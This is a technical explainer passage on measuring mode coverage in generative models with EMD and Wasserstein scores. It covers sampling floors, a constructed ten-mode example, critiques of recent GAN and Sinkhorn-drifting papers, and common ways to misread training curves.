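Counting recovered modes requires a sensible threshold. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) follows GANs for 30,000 steps, with three seeds, on a grid of 25 Gaussians. It counts a mode as recovered if at least one of 5,000 samples lies within three mode widths of the centre, although a perfect model would put about 200 there. Logging each mode's share of the samples avoids choosing a threshold. The paper also compares two independent real samples, which is a good control because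 it shows how large the histogram score is by chance.

Some models must give several answers to one input, such as a model that steers a robot past an obstacle it can pass on either side. For these models, the correct answers found have to be counted for each input separately, because the outputs pooled over all inputs might contain every answer even if the model misses one each time. *EBGAN-MDN* (2025) reports both the share of inputs for which the model finds every correct answer and the average number it finds per input. A model that always finds two answers out of three scores 0 on the first measure and 2 on the second.

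### Ten modes, one at a time

The constructed run below shows what such a log looks like, using the earlier 2-dimensional mixture of ten equal modes in a row, 10 units apart. The model starts with the mode at one end and adds the next eight in order, dividing its samples equally among the modes it has at each stage. The tenth mode then grows gradually to a tenth of the samples. Each score compares 10,000 generated points with 10,000 real ones.

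| Modes the model generates | Population EMD | Expected score | Samples in the tenth mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | about 45 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | about 25 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | about 5 | 0 |
| 10, the last with 8% of the samples | 1 | about 1.2 | about 800 |
| 10, the last with 9% | 0.5 | about 0.8 | about 900 |
| 10, all with 10% | 0 | about 0.6 | about 1,000 |

Every new mode lowers the score by 5, so the curve goes down in nine equal steps. The curve drops abruptly if a mode appears suddenly and gradually if it grows slowly. As the tenth mode grows, each additional 1% of the samples that lands in it lowers the population EMD by 0.5.

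The remaining error drops below the floor of 0.6 when the tenth mode reaches about 8.8% of the samples. At 9%, the expected score is 0.8, one standard deviation above the floor, so the score from a single checkpoint can't distinguish this model from a perfect one. The shortfall is still detectable in the counts, because a perfect model would put 1,000 samples in the tenth mode, with a standard deviation of 30, and 900 is more than three standard deviations below that.

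The height of the curve doesn't show how many modes the model has. If the model generated every second mode, with 20% of the samples in each, the EMD would be 5, the same as for the model with nine modes. A model that generated only the fifth mode would score about the same as the model with the first five, because the ten mode centres are an average of 25 units from the fifth.

In 100 dimensions the same run would start at about 48 and end between 11 and 12. The first steps would still be obvious, but the last one would shrink from 5 to less than 2.

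### Two recent training curves

Chandana, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs*, tested GANs with two discriminators on eight Gaussians arranged in a circle of radius 2. They trained for 25,000 epochs, plotted 1,000 samples every 5,000 epochs, and plotted the Wasserstein distance and a symmetric KL divergence over training. An ordinary GAN jumped from mode to mode and never covered all eight at once. Both the earlier two-discriminator GAN and their new version did, and their Wasserstein distances approached zero, faster for the new version.

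On this circle of eight modes, a model stuck on one mode has an EMD of about 2.5, and a model that misses one mode and gives its share to a neighbour has an EMD of 0.19. With 1,000 points in each sample, a perfect model would score between 0.1 and 0.2, so on an axis that runs to 2.5, a curve near zero could come from a model that covers either seven or all eight modes. The sample plots are better evidence of full coverage.

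The claim of faster convergence is weaker. The new GAN used a learning rate of 0.001 and the older one 0.0002, which alone could explain the difference. The paper also gives only one random seed for the new GAN, with settings chosen after tuning, and does not plot a floor.

He, Khangaonkar and colleagues (2026) scored their models much more often in *Sinkhorn-Drifting Generative Models*. Drifting models generate a sample in one step. During training, each generated point moves towards nearby real points and away from other generated ones, and a temperature sets how near a point must be to count. The simplest version only requires each generated point's weights to add up to 1, so all the generated points can crowd around the same mode. The Sinkhorn version also requires every real point to receive its share of the weight, as a transport plan does.

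In an experiment on eight Gaussians, the squared W2 was computed every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. At a temperature of 0.1, the simplest version collapsed to one mode and its squared W2 ended at about 7 to 8. The Sinkhorn version covered all eight modes and ended below 1. With the modes on a circle of radius 2, a model that produced only one of them would have a squared W2 of 8, which is consistent with the collapsed result. Missing one mode would add only about 0.3, so a model could miss three non-adjacent modes and still stay below 1. Here too, the evidence for full coverage therefore comes from the plotted samples.

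Their image experiments compared finished models by a score they call "EMD", which is also a squared W2. On handwritten digits, a baseline drifting model scored 73 to 80 at temperatures up to 0.05, and a classifier recognised the requested digit only 10% of the time, no better than chance. The Sinkhorn version scored between 6.9 and 8.6, with accuracy near 100%. At a temperature of 0.1, the baseline had the lower score (5.63 against 6.91) but also the lower accuracy (95% against 100%). The table doesn't include the score between two sets of real images, so a reader can't tell whether a gap of 1.3 between scores this low is meaningful.

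On faces, He and colleagues compared 1,000 generated and 1,000 real points per class in 512 dimensions. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 10 lowered the baseline's average score from 453 to 156, while the Sinkhorn version stayed between 138 and 144. That narrow range could be the best the model can do, or it could be mostly the sampling floor, the score that finite samples would produce even if the model were perfect. Computing the score between two real samples would help to show which.

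### Four ways to misread the curve

The numbers in this table come from the ten-mode mixture with 10,000 points a side, unless the row gives another size.

| What the curve does | The mistaken reading | What the rest of the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| It stops falling at 0.6 in 2 dimensions, or at 11 to 12 in 100 | Training has stalled short of the data | Real samples score the same, and all ten modes have about 10% of the samples |
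| It falls from 45 to 25 as the model moves from the first mode to the gap between the fifth and sixth | The model has gained modes | Almost no samples lie near any mode centre |
| In 100 dimensions, it falls from about 12 to between 4 and 5 against a training set of 10,000 points | The model has become much better | The score against held-out data is still 11 to 12, so the model is copying |
| It jumps from 0.6 to about 1.8 in 2 dimensions | The model has lost a mode | The last evaluation used 1,000 points a side, and real samples of that size also score about 1.8 |

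Collapse within the modes also lowers the curve, from about 12 to about 10 in 100 dimensions, and the mode counts don't show it. The average distance between two generated points in the same mode is worth logging as well, because it falls from 14.1 to 0 under this kind of collapse.

Assigning each sample to its nearest centre would also miscount the samples in the gap. They would all be assigned to the fifth and sixth modes, and the log would wrongly show two modes there. In 2 dimensions, the evaluator can avoid this by counting only samples within three mode widths of a centre. In 100 dimensions, it should instead check whether generated points are about as far from their nearest centre as real points are.

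A changed sample size is easiest to overlook early in training, when the score is 45 and the floor hardly affects it. Developers often use small samples for frequent checks and a large one for the final report, which makes the curve drop at the end even if the model has not changed. A new version of the feature network or a different Sinkhorn ε can cause the same kind of jump. Rescoring an old checkpoint with the new settings shows how much of the jump is due to them.
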